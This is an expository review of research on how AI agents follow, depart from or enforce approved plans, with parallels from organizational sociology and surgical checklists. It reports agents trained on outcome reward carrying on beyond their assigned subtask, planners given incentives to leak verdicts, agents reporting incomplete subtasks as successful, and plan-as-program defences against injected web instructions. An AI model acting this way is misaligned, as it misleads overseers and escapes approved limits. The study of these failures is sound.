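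Giving the executor the orchestrator's full history doesn't necessarily help. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a system on 50 general tasks. The system completed 86% when subagents received only an instruction, 84% when they also received the full history, and 96% when the orchestrator chose which parts to include. The best version completed only five more tasks than the instruction-only version, which could be chance. The study measured success and cost, so it can't show whether selecting the history also lets the orchestrator pass on the answer it expects.

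Information can also get lost when executors report back to the orchestrator. When a website refused access to a page, single agents answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, while Stojanovska and colleagues' orchestrators answered only 54% correctly when they had to delegate. One likely reason is that the orchestrator often wasn't informed that the page had failed to open. In one case, it kept telling executors to use a website that blocked them.

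Telling executors to report such failures raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent economic growth from 35% to 44%, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 73% to 64%. These reports matter to the person who approved the plan even if they don't improve accuracy. When a comparison city publishes no admissions data, the official can choose another one only if they learn that the executor failed.

### A final step that ignores the subanswers

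The step that combines the answers has to see the original question, so it can answer that question directly and disregard the executors' work. This happens, but Stojanovska and colleagues rarely saw orchestrators openly reject a correct answer. In one case, an executor correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator, gpt-oss-120b, believed the year was 2022 and decided the executor was wrong. Across all the models, orchestrators challenged only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct replies. They more often asked for the same fact again, after 6.4% of correct replies about older facts and 8.8% about newer ones.

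Orchestrators more often bypassed the executors altogether, answering from memory for 21% of the facts when they were free to do so. Developers can prevent this by requiring an executor's reply to every approved subquestion, although the final step could still fail to use the reply.

The low rate of open rejection doesn't show that orchestrators relied on the replies, because an orchestrator that already had the right answer would have had no reason to object. The replies were also single facts, which leave little room for interpretation. When a model has to combine four findings about asthma in a final step, it could play down one that conflicts with its answer without rejecting it. In factored decomposition, the subanswers sometimes supported several answer choices, and the model picked one without explaining why.

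Corrupting subanswers tests reliance on them more directly, and even factored decomposition did only moderately well. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained an error that should almost certainly have changed the final answer. Under factored decomposition, the answer changed only 33.6% of the time, so the model probably overlooked or overrode the error in about half the cases where it should have changed the answer. In some of those cases, the model may have been right to override it.

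### Training the whole system on the final result

If developers train the planner, executors and final step together on the final result, training can reward the planner for writing subquestions that give away the verdict. Suppose the planner can already guess the verdict from a press release, while an executor working independently sometimes finds confusing evidence and reports the opposite. Subquestions that give away the verdict will then lead to success more often, and because the planner shares the reward, training will make them more common.

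Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) saw parts of this process in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*. They trained an agent that opens a separate branch for each subtask and brings back only a summary. When rewarded only for the outcome, the agent often finished its subtask and then carried on with later parts of the task in the same branch. It could do this because each branch starts with a copy of the entire main conversation, so the separation only keeps the branch's details out of the main conversation.

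To discourage this, the researchers had another model compare each branch's instructions with its summary, and subtracted 0.2 from the reward for branches that had gone beyond their subtask. They also penalized failed tool calls and doing too much work in the main conversation. Accuracy on a set of hard research questions was 42.0% before training, 56.7% after training with the outcome reward alone, and 62.0% with the penalties added. Keeping to the subtask may have helped, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three penalties.

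The reward never falls below zero, so the penalty has no effect on an attempt that fails anyway. In the earlier example, the agent succeeded 70% of the time when it followed the plan and 80% when it took a shortcut. If the shortcut meant leaving the subtask, its average reward would be 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.64, less than the 0.70 for following the plan. But a shortcut that succeeded 90% of the time would earn 0.72, and training would still favour it. The judge is also given only the summary of the branch, so it could miss extra work the agent doesn't mention.

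*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty in a system where one model alternates between two roles. One role chooses where to continue the search and writes an instruction, and the other, the executor, carries it out. The judge also receives brief records of what the executor looked up, which should make unreported work easier to catch. Some versions add a penalty of 1 for instructions that ask the executor to produce the solution instead of new evidence, such as "Propose Candidate A as the answer". If the detector catches such an instruction, the penalty cancels its whole reward.

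Zhang and colleagues, whose planner ended up doing the reasoning agent's work, also measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. After training on final answers, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

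Zhang and colleagues' agents and the branches in context folding could see the earlier conversation, so they were not fully isolated. In a fully isolated system, a planner could pass on the answer only through the text of its subquestions. These experiments don't show that training leads planners to do this, although planners have an incentive to.

Fixing the approved subquestions before training would remove this route, because the planner could not reword them to earn more reward. The final step could still learn to ignore the executors' subanswers if it can guess the verdict from the original question. Swapping subanswers at each training checkpoint, as with plans, would show whether this happens.

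## What enforcing a plan costs and gains

Isolation enforces a plan by limiting what the executor can see. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, it lowered accuracy by about four points compared with an ordinary chain of thought. Software can also control what the executor does next, by giving it one step at a time or turning the plan into a program before work starts. Whether this helps depends on how often the plan is good and how much damage a bad one does.

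### A plan as text and a plan as control flow

Oota and colleagues compared three ways of running the same agent. In the first, the agent had no plan and chose each action after seeing the result of the last. In the second, it wrote a plan, and the software added the plan to the instructions of the same step-by-step agent. In the third, the model named the type of plan it wanted, and the software switched to an executor built for that type:

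- A predefined plan is a fixed list, which the executor works through without replanning.
- A sequential plan can change after each step.
- A hierarchical plan splits the task into subgoals and splits those again, and separate workers carry out the pieces.
- A search plan is a set of competing plans. The executor tries each one from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best attempt.

The models wrote their own plans, and nobody approved them. The tasks came from ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified and two tests of web agents, Mind2Web and WebArena. The table shows how often the agent carried out every checkable step in order when it had the plan only as text:

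| Tasks | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4% | 36.7% | 21.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 23.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 21.5% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6% | 39.2% | 31.2% | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6 | 36.1% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
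| Mind2Web | Gemma 4 | 28.2% | 24.8% | 13.4% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 21.2% | 0% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.1% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 0% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 45.0% | 24.7% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 42.2% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 61.4% | 65.9% | 53.9% | 52.3% | 32.5% |

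The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the benchmarks. That range leaves out WebArena, where agents did better, and doesn't fit Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. The WebArena figures are less certain than the others because the paper's text gives a different range, 65.6% to 69.1%, for the same measure.

Long plans fail this test more often partly because one missed step fails the whole run. An agent that carries out each step 80% of the time would complete about 37% of plans with four or five steps and 23% of those with six or seven, which is close to DeepSeek-V4's results on ALFWorld. Gemma's drop from 49.6% to 4.8% is much too steep to explain this way, so it probably followed each step less reliably in longer plans.

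The rates are also rough. On 100 ALFWorld logs, the automatic check agreed only weakly with two human annotators (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), about as much as they agreed with each other (0.35). When an agent wanders, retries and doubles back, people can reasonably disagree about whether it followed its plan.

### What the software enforced

Oota and colleagues didn't apply this check to the enforced runs. They counted them as faithful "by construction" because the software's records show that it sent out the steps in the right order. But sending a step to the executor doesn't ensure that the executor does it. The instructions for the predefined, hierarchical and search executors call each step or plan a "HINT" and tell the executor to "IGNORE it" if the task needs something else.

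The enforced runs also left much of their plans unfinished. Agents with a predefined plan completed every step on 54% to 73% of ALFWorld tasks, depending on the model, and on 1% of SWE-bench tasks. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans for SWE-bench averaged almost 14 steps, of which it completed about two within its limit on actions. It still fixed 44.2% of the bugs, more than with any other type of plan. Because it completed so few of the steps, the benefit must have come from something other than carrying out the whole plan, such as dividing the work among fresh workers or getting the first few steps right.

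### How much of the gain comes from enforcement

The paper's main results are that success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Both compare DeepSeek-V4 with its plan as text against the enforced plan type that turned out best on that benchmark. When the software enforced the type that the model had chosen for itself, the gains were smaller:

| Tasks | No plan | Plan as text | Model's chosen type, enforced | Best type, enforced |
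|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |

The models were poor at choosing a type. Their choices did no better than the same mix of types assigned to tasks at random.

The search executor also has an unfair advantage, because it makes more than three attempts per task on average. To measure this advantage, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times and had the same judge pick the best attempt:

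| Tasks and model | One run | Three runs, judge picks | Three runs, any success counts | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 29.6% |

For DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, extra attempts account for about 9 of the 48 points that search gained over a single run without a plan. For Qwen3.6 they account for about half of the gain, and on SWE-bench for all of it. The hierarchical executor behind the SWE-bench result uses more model calls, though it doesn't make repeated attempts. Three ordinary runs and a judge would have achieved 5 of the 8 points that the executor gained over a plan given as text.

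The rest of search's advantage on ALFWorld may come from variety. The search instructions require plans that differ, for example in where they look for an object, whereas an agent run three times in the ordinary way can make the same wrong guess each time. Search doesn't enforce an approved plan, though, because the agent tries several plans and someone else picks the winner afterwards.

The predefined executor is closest to what a person who approves a plan would expect. With DeepSeek-V4, it solved 55.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 48.0% when the plan was only text. The two were almost equal on SWE-bench (37.2% with the executor and 36.0% with text), and the executor did worse on WebArena (37.2%, compared with 47.2% with text). So enforcing a single plan had a much smaller and less reliable effect than the main results suggest.

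### Plans written as programs

A stricter method is to write the plan as a program before the agent reads any outside material. Security researchers developed it to keep agents from following new instructions in the text of a web page. In CaMeL, a 2025 system, a model turns the user's request into code, and an interpreter runs it. Information found during the run can fill in the program's variables but can't add steps. A person could approve the program, but CaMeL doesn't require it.

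Enforcing a plan can substantially reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that CaMeL and similar defences reduced completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They consider the usual comparison unfair, because it gives the protected agent no human help but assumes that someone approves every risky action of the unprotected one. If both agents had unlimited approvals, the protected agent would complete some of the tasks it now fails.

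A newer system did better than the agents without enforcement. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that writes and tests a Python program before it opens the live website. It completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks. An agent that chose its actions one at a time completed 66.7% with access to the websites' programming interfaces and 55.1% with only a browser.

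Enforcement probably doesn't explain all of this gain, because the researchers prepared a documented set of operations for each website by hand, and the agent could test its code and repair it after a failure. The agent was much slower, taking 327 seconds per task, against 87 for the step-by-step agent that could use the programming interfaces. But the result shows that a plan fixed in advance need not lower success when the planner knows what each operation does.

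The tasks also suited the method. Chow and colleagues sort web tasks into three kinds:

| Kind of task | Example | Share of WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| A program can do everything | Add the highest-rated headphones under $200 to the cart | 81% |
| The steps are fixed, but a model has to interpret text | Summarize the reviews of a product | 19% |
| The steps depend on what the agent reads | Find the email from my boss and do what it says | 0% |

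A fixed program can't do the third kind of task at all. An earlier analysis found none in WebArena, but much investigative work is of this kind. If the health department's agent found a report of a change in asthma coding, the sensible next step might be to request the old coding manual, a step nobody could have listed beforehand.

Long tasks on a computer screen are also hard to plan in advance, because the planner can't predict what each window will look like. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that such plans could work if they included checks and fallback branches. Without these, the agent managed only short jobs, such as changing a font size, and failed on tasks with several goals or many dependent edits.

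An approver can use this idea too. The plan for the low-emission zone could name a third comparison city to use if either of the first two publishes no admissions data. The official would then approve the fallback with the rest of the plan, and the executor could switch cities without departing from what was approved.

### When people approve a flawed plan

Enforcement does the most harm when the plan is wrong, because the executor can't correct it. Employees exploit this weakness when they "work to rule". Liu and colleagues' agents often did worse with an incomplete plan than with none. Approval should reduce this risk, since reviewers can reject a bad plan before it runs, but they may miss its flaws.

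*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant built on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model. Each participant worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and the assistant's plans for three of them were flawed. Half the participants could edit the plans before the assistant ran them. The others had to accept the plans but still stated whether they trusted each one to produce a correct result. That statement of trust is the closest measurement here to approving a plan, though it isn't quite the same.

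Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted correct and flawed plans equally often, 87% of the time on average. Trust in the three flawed plans ranged from 79% to 97% across the two groups of these participants. If these answers had been approvals, most of the flawed plans would have passed review.

Some of this trust was reasonable. Without human involvement, the assistant completed the credit card task correctly in 78% of cases despite its flawed plan, and a repair booking in 44%. The clearest mistake was on a currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step. The software could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Between 80% and 89% of these participants trusted the plan, and none of the 127 got a correct result. About half of them could check and override each action while the assistant worked, but they couldn't add the missing step.

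Editing raised success on the currency task only from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also edited plans that were already correct, and average plan quality fell slightly. On an alarm-setting task with a correct plan and automatic execution, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan.

The flaw in the currency plan came from a rule specific to the software. The tutorial explained the rule, but the plan would look fine to anyone who had forgotten it. Experts reviewing plans in their own field might do much better. The health official would probably notice a missing comparison city, but might not know that one of the cities had opened its own zone during the study.

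### The break-even point

Suppose a share *q* of approved plans are good. On these, enforcement raises the success rate by *g* compared with an executor that may depart from the plan. On the others, it lowers success by *L*. Enforcement then improves average success if

*q* · *g* > (1 − *q*) · *L*, or equivalently *q* > *L* / (*g* + *L*)

We can estimate the break-even share of good plans using results from He and colleagues, whose assistant produced a correct result for 66.7% of high-quality plans, 59% of medium-quality plans and 1.8% of low-quality plans. If we assume that an executor free to depart from the plan would succeed half the time whatever the plan, enforcing a high-quality plan raises the success rate by 66.7 − 50 = 16.7 percentage points, and enforcing a low-quality one lowers it by 50 − 1.8 = 48.2. For a mix of these two kinds, enforcement breaks even when 48.2 / (16.7 + 48.2),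 or 74%, of approved plans are high-quality. It would lower average success if more than about a quarter were low-quality.

The answer depends heavily on how good the free executor is and how serious the flaws are:

| Success of the free executor | Share of good plans needed if bad ones succeed 1.8% of the time | Share needed if bad ones succeed 59% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59% | None |
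| 50% | 74% | None |
| 60% | 90% | 13% |
| 65% | 97% | 78% |

The low-quality figure comes mostly from the currency task, so it is better read as an example of a severe flaw than as a typical rate. The quality levels also came from different tasks, which weren't equally hard. Still, the table shows why enforcement becomes harder to justify as executors improve. A more capable executor gains less from being held to a good plan, and could fix more of the bad ones if allowed to depart from them.

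Enforcement works better when reviewers catch bad plans. Suppose 70% of proposed plans are good and the free executor succeeds half the time. If reviewers approve every plan, enforcement lowers average success by 2.8 percentage points. If they approve every good plan and reject half of the bad ones, 82% of approved plans are good, and enforcement raises average success on those plans by 5.2 points. Participants in He and colleagues' study trusted good and flawed plans equally often, and reviewers like them would leave the share of good plans at 70%.

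A plan can be worth enforcing for reasons other than success. In the earlier worked example, the shortcut's success rate was ten points higher than the plan's, so *g* is −10 points even when the plan is good. Enforcement therefore cannot raise measured success, whatever share of plans are good. The official might still want it, because a verdict backed by two comparison cities is easier to defend than one copied from a press release. For enforcement to be worthwhile in this calculation, the official would have to value a more defensible verdict at more than ten points of success.

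### Strict execution, fresh approval and free departure

Enforcement can leave room for open replanning, as long as someone approves each change. With 70% good plans and the same success rates as before, suppose the executor notices four out of five flawed plans and the approver accepts a good replacement each time:

| Policy | Success on good plans | Success on flawed plans | Average | New approvals per 100 tasks |
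|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict execution | 66.7% | 1.8% | 47.2% | 0 |
| Free departure | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Replanning with fresh approval | 66.7% | 53.7% | 62.8% | 24 |

Replanning with approval does much better than the other two policies. Under these assumptions, it would beat free departure even if the executor noticed only 15% of the flawed plans. But the calculation favors replanning, because it ignores false alarms on good plans and assumes that people judge replacement plans well.

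Oota and colleagues' results allow a partial comparison, because their sequential executor revises its plan after each step, though without asking anyone. The middle column is the nearest thing to strict execution:

| Tasks | Model | Plan as text | Fixed plan, one step at a time | Plan revised after each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% |
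| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6 | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| SWE-bench | Gemma 4 | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6 | 33.8% | 36.4% | 31.5% |
| WebArena | Gemma 4 | 30.4% | 29.0% | 36.4% |

Revising the plan helped all three models on ALFWorld, where the agent doesn't know in advance where anything is. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) fits this result, since it holds that planning one step at a time is most useful when the agent has to gather information first. On SWE-bench, two of the three models did better with the fixed plan. Revision lets an agent correct a bad plan, but the agent can also make a good plan worse, much as He and colleagues' participants did.

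Rules that forbid new steps do worst when the task changes. *Kaer* (2026) tested multi-agent systems on 14 tasks with obstacles or information missing at the start. With two recent OpenAI models, the ControlValve system completed the fewest tasks, mainly because its rules blocked agents and instructions that became necessary only during the work. It completed more without those rules. The Kaer system, which can add steps after a failure, completed 8 of the 14.

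Kaer replans only when an agent reports that a subtask has failed. In some runs, the first plan left out a necessary data source or an agent returned an incomplete list, but the system never replanned because the agents reported every subtask as successful. The health department's agent could fail in the same way if it treated a search that found no coding changes as proof that there weren't any. A system that replans this way therefore also needs some check on subtasks reported as successful.

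Asking for fresh approval also adds to approval fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues suggest asking users whether they trust a piece of information, where possible, instead of whether they approve each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can confirm once that the email is trustworthy, and the agent can then do all ten. Their agent, which plans around its security rules and can ask this kind of question, needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions on AgentDojo than an earlier system. They counted the requests the agent would have made and assumed that people would approve them, so they didn't test whether people would notice a bad request.

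## Written procedures and actual work in human organizations

Sociologists began studying the gap between official procedures and actual work long before AI agents existed. Researchers compared what people did with procedures that a company board, a government or a hospital had formally adopted. In most of the AI experiments, by contrast, the models wrote their own plans and nobody had approved them.

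### Why organizations adopt rules they don't follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organizations have so many formal rules when researchers kept finding that people broke them. The standard answer was that departments, job descriptions and written policies coordinate complicated work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan added that organizations also adopt the structures society regards as proper because the public, the courts and funders then accept these organizations as well run. This legitimacy brings in money and protects against accusations of negligence, whether or not the structures improve the work. For example, a bus company has to serve its required routes even if the buses are empty.

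Rules adopted for this reason often fit the work badly because they are general and the work is specific. A government curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in a particular classroom. The rules also come from different sources and can contradict each other. An organization could refuse to follow them, follow them rigidly and cut itself off from outsiders, admit that they don't work, or promise to reform. Meyer and Rowan thought each option would reduce the organization's legitimacy or make it harder to function.

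Decoupling avoids these problems by keeping the rules on paper while letting staff work as circumstances require. This lasts only if nobody checks the work carefully, because in such an organization, trying to keep work in line with the rules "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency." Organizations therefore delegate work to professionals without supervising them closely, avoid collecting data on results, and turn inspections into formalities. They also set vague goals, which, like vacuous plans, are hard to violate. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and schools aim to produce students rather than learning.

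Managers, staff and outsiders assume that everyone is doing their job properly, and this assumption takes the place of inspection. Meyer and Rowan call this the "logic of confidence" and don't consider it fraudulent. Staff who believe in the organization often work hard to make things turn out well, partly by cooperating in ways the rules don't allow.

Meyer and Rowan expected some organizations to decouple their formal structure from their real work more than others. Customers can inspect a car, so a car manufacturer has to work efficiently and has good reason to keep the two close. A school's achievements are harder to judge, so it depends more on looking like a proper school. Their paper was theoretical and didn't measure how often decoupling happens.

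### Procedures that people skip and procedures that don't help

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. An organization can adopt a policy and not carry it out, or it can carry out the policy without serving its goal. They argue that growing demands for accountability and transparency pressure organizations to follow their policies. This pressure should make skipped procedures less common, but it may also lead staff to spend more time on steps that are easy to check and achieve little.

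Suppose a health department requires its analysts to check every study for changes in recording practices. One analyst skips the check, while another does it every time and files the result but never lets it affect a conclusion. An audit that compares the work with the procedure would catch only the first analyst.

Decoupling can be unintentional. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under the same pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. When local offices responded without coordination across the company, some decoupled intentionally and others did so without meaning to.

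### Executive pay plans and share buybacks

Decoupling is hard to measure because organizations rarely publish evidence that they ignore their own rules. It is easier to measure for two policies of large American companies, because public records show both what a company announced and what it did.

A long-term incentive plan pays executives extra if the company meets profit targets over several years. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied more than 400 companies over ten years and found 197 new plans. Companies announced no awards under 102 of them (52%). Slow implementation doesn't explain this, because every company that used its plan made the first awards in the year it adopted the plan.

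Investors rewarded both groups. The table shows how much more a company's shares returned, on average, than expected:

| Period or explanation | Plans that companies used | Plans that companies never used |
|---|---|---|
| Two days around the announcement | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| About 13 months | 1.59% | 1.96% |
| Two days, if the company said the plan would align executives with shareholders | 2.15% | 2.83% |
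| Two days, without this explanation | 1.44% | 1.37% |

Share prices responded more to how a company explained its plan than to whether the company used the plan. Investors could often have spotted unused plans, because companies typically announced a plan and its first awards in the same document.

Unused plans may also have protected chief executives from closer supervision. Many investors wanted companies to separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair. In the study's statistical model, the odds that a company separated the two jobs in a given year were about 56% lower if it had adopted an unused plan in the previous three years than if it had adopted no plan. Companies that adopted plans may have differed in other ways, so the plans may not have caused all of this difference.

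*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) found that incentive plans that were adopted but not used were especially common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had performed badly. Later adopters were more likely than early ones to adopt plans for appearances, and less likely to use them.

The second policy is the share buyback, in which a company returns cash to shareholders by buying its own shares. A buyback plan is a good human counterpart to an AI agent's approved plan. Staff write it, the board approves it, and it typically states how many shares the company may buy and how it will pay for them. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied 412 companies, which adopted 544 of these plans between September 1986 and December 1990.

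In an average year, a company with an active share buyback plan bought 9% of the shares still available under it. At that rate, it would complete about 38% of the plan in five years (1 − 0.91⁵). Companies bought fewer shares when the chief executive had more power over the board, which Westphal and Zajac measured partly by the proportion of directors appointed after the chief executive. Companies also bought fewer if they shared directors with companies that had left buybacks unfinished, or if they had previously left an incentive plan unused. Westphal and Zajac conclude that companies learn from experience, and from each other, that they can get away with not carrying out their plans.

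These effects are fairly small. After the researchers accounted for other factors, a one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's power lowered annual purchases by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 9%. Executive power therefore explains only a little of why companies left so much of these plans undone.

Some companies probably had innocent reasons for not finishing their buybacks. The plans didn't say when the company would buy the shares, so a company that had bought none hadn't clearly broken its plan. It might have needed the cash for a lawsuit or a new project. Westphal and Zajac accept that this happens but doubt that such events would coincide with powerful executives and shared directors across hundreds of companies. This is a reasonable defence of the overall pattern, but it can't show that any particular plan was only for appearances.

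Some management standards, such as the ISO 9000 family for quality, require an outside auditor to check that a company meets the requirements before certifying it. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*, surveyed certified companies in China and found that they differed in how much they used the standard in their daily work, so passing an audit was not enough to show that a company followed the standard the rest of the time. Companies complied more when their customers cared about the standard, monitored them and seemed likely to penalize violations.

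### Surgical checklists and patient outcomes

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it in three phases: sign-in before anaesthesia, time-out before the first incision, and sign-out before the patient leaves the operating room. Some items are checks, such as confirming the patient's identity, and others prompt discussion. Hospitals use the same short list for many operations and keep records of the checklist and the patients, so researchers can study both kinds of decoupling.

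In an early study, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths within 30 days fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%, even though teams didn't complete every item. But the study had no comparison hospitals, and introducing the checklist may have changed how staff worked together in other ways.

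The Canadian province of Ontario then made checklists mandatory. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted them. NEJM Journal Watch reports that each period included more than 100,000 procedures and that the researchers found no difference in deaths. The complication rate fell only from 3.86% to 3.82%.

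The Ontario sample was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the first study. Complications fell by about 36% in that study, and the same relative drop in Ontario would have been 1.4 percentage points. With 100,000 operations in each period, chance alone would seldom change the rate by more than 0.2 points. The mandate therefore almost certainly had a much smaller effect in its first months than the first study suggested.

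Either kind of decoupling could explain this. Teams may not have gone through the checklist, or they may have done so with little benefit to patients. The Ontario study couldn't separate these explanations because it relied on the hospitals' own reports, which put checklist use at 98%. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted such figures. Other critics pointed out that staff had no formal training and that three months was a short time to judge the results. Ontario's patients also had far fewer complications to begin with, so there was less room for improvement.

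### What staff recorded and what they did

Direct observation of operations suggests that official reports often overstate compliance with surgical checklists. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using the checklist was standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) analysed 854 direct observations from ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and attributed this to the way the hospital had introduced the checklist.

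Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, made the closest comparison by checking video against the medical record for the same 45 operations. All took place in one gynaecological operating room in Copenhagen, where a nurse ticked off the items on a computer. The hospital's version of the checklist had 28 items. According to the records, teams completed an average of 89% of them, but the researchers saw only 47% on video. The gap varied greatly between items, as these results from the time-out show:

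| Item | Operations where the team did it on video | Operations where the record shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity | 45 | 45 |
| Confirm the procedure | 45 | 45 |
| Surgeon reviews possible critical events | 31 | 41 |
| Anaesthesia staff review possible critical events | 10 | 40 |
| Team members introduce themselves | 3 | 43 |
| Confirm the patient's position | 0 | 43 |

The researchers' strict scoring explains part of the gap. They credited an item only if someone said it aloud during the right phase. Staff checked the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but almost never said so. They counted instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. When they discussed the patient's position, they did so before anaesthesia. These patients may have been just as safe, although an early count can miss a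 sponge that the surgeon uses afterwards.

The missing introductions are harder to excuse, because team members have to introduce themselves aloud. The records also show a sign-out in 42 operations, but the researchers saw one at the right time in only 36, so at least six of the recorded sign-outs didn't happen when they should have.

The pattern of ticks suggests that nurses often filled in the record out of habit. In 31 operations, the sign-in record was mostly complete, and 12 of its 15 items had a tick every time. In the other 14, the same five items were blank every time. Video showed that no team completed more than 60% of the sign-in. Some records also omitted checks that teams had done. Teams confirmed the patient's identity at sign-in in all 45 operations, but only 39 records show this.

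The study was too small to show whether skipped items harmed patients. Møller and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of operating room recordings in which teams that performed the checklist well had better patient outcomes, but those teams may have been better in other ways too.

In *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital*, researchers found checklists for 89% of operations under general anaesthetic in May 2012, soon after staff training, but for only 18% in November. Only 40 of the 187 checklists they found were fully complete. Some forms may have been lost, but a manager who looked at these records would still have known that something was wrong. In Copenhagen, by contrast, a manager who saw a figure of 89% might have thought the checklist was working well.

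Hospitals can improve adherence by changing the procedure as well as by pressing staff to follow it. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organization, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence to its surgical checklist from 30% to 96% of operations over two years. The hospital had at first expected surgeons to lead the checklist but had not specified their role. It later clarified what it expected and worked with staff to adapt the checklist to local needs.

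### Plans as resources for action

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman disagreed with treating departures from a plan as a problem. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she argued that people use plans as resources when they act, but that plans don't determine what they do. Someone about to canoe through rapids might plan to keep left and pass between two rocks, but once in the water, they respond to the current as it comes. The plan helps by getting the canoe into a good position, even if the canoeist abandons the rest of it.

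On this view, vagueness in a plan can be a strength, because nobody knows in advance exactly what each step will require. Anyone who compares the plan with the actions line by line misunderstands its purpose. A person may use a plan well while departing from it, or follow every step without understanding the situation.

Suchman's main evidence came from videos of people using a photocopier with a computerized help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each copying job, and it tried to match users' actions to that plan. But it could detect only a few of their actions, such as pressing a button. Users sometimes misunderstood the job while doing things that fitted the plan, so neither they nor the system detected the mistake.

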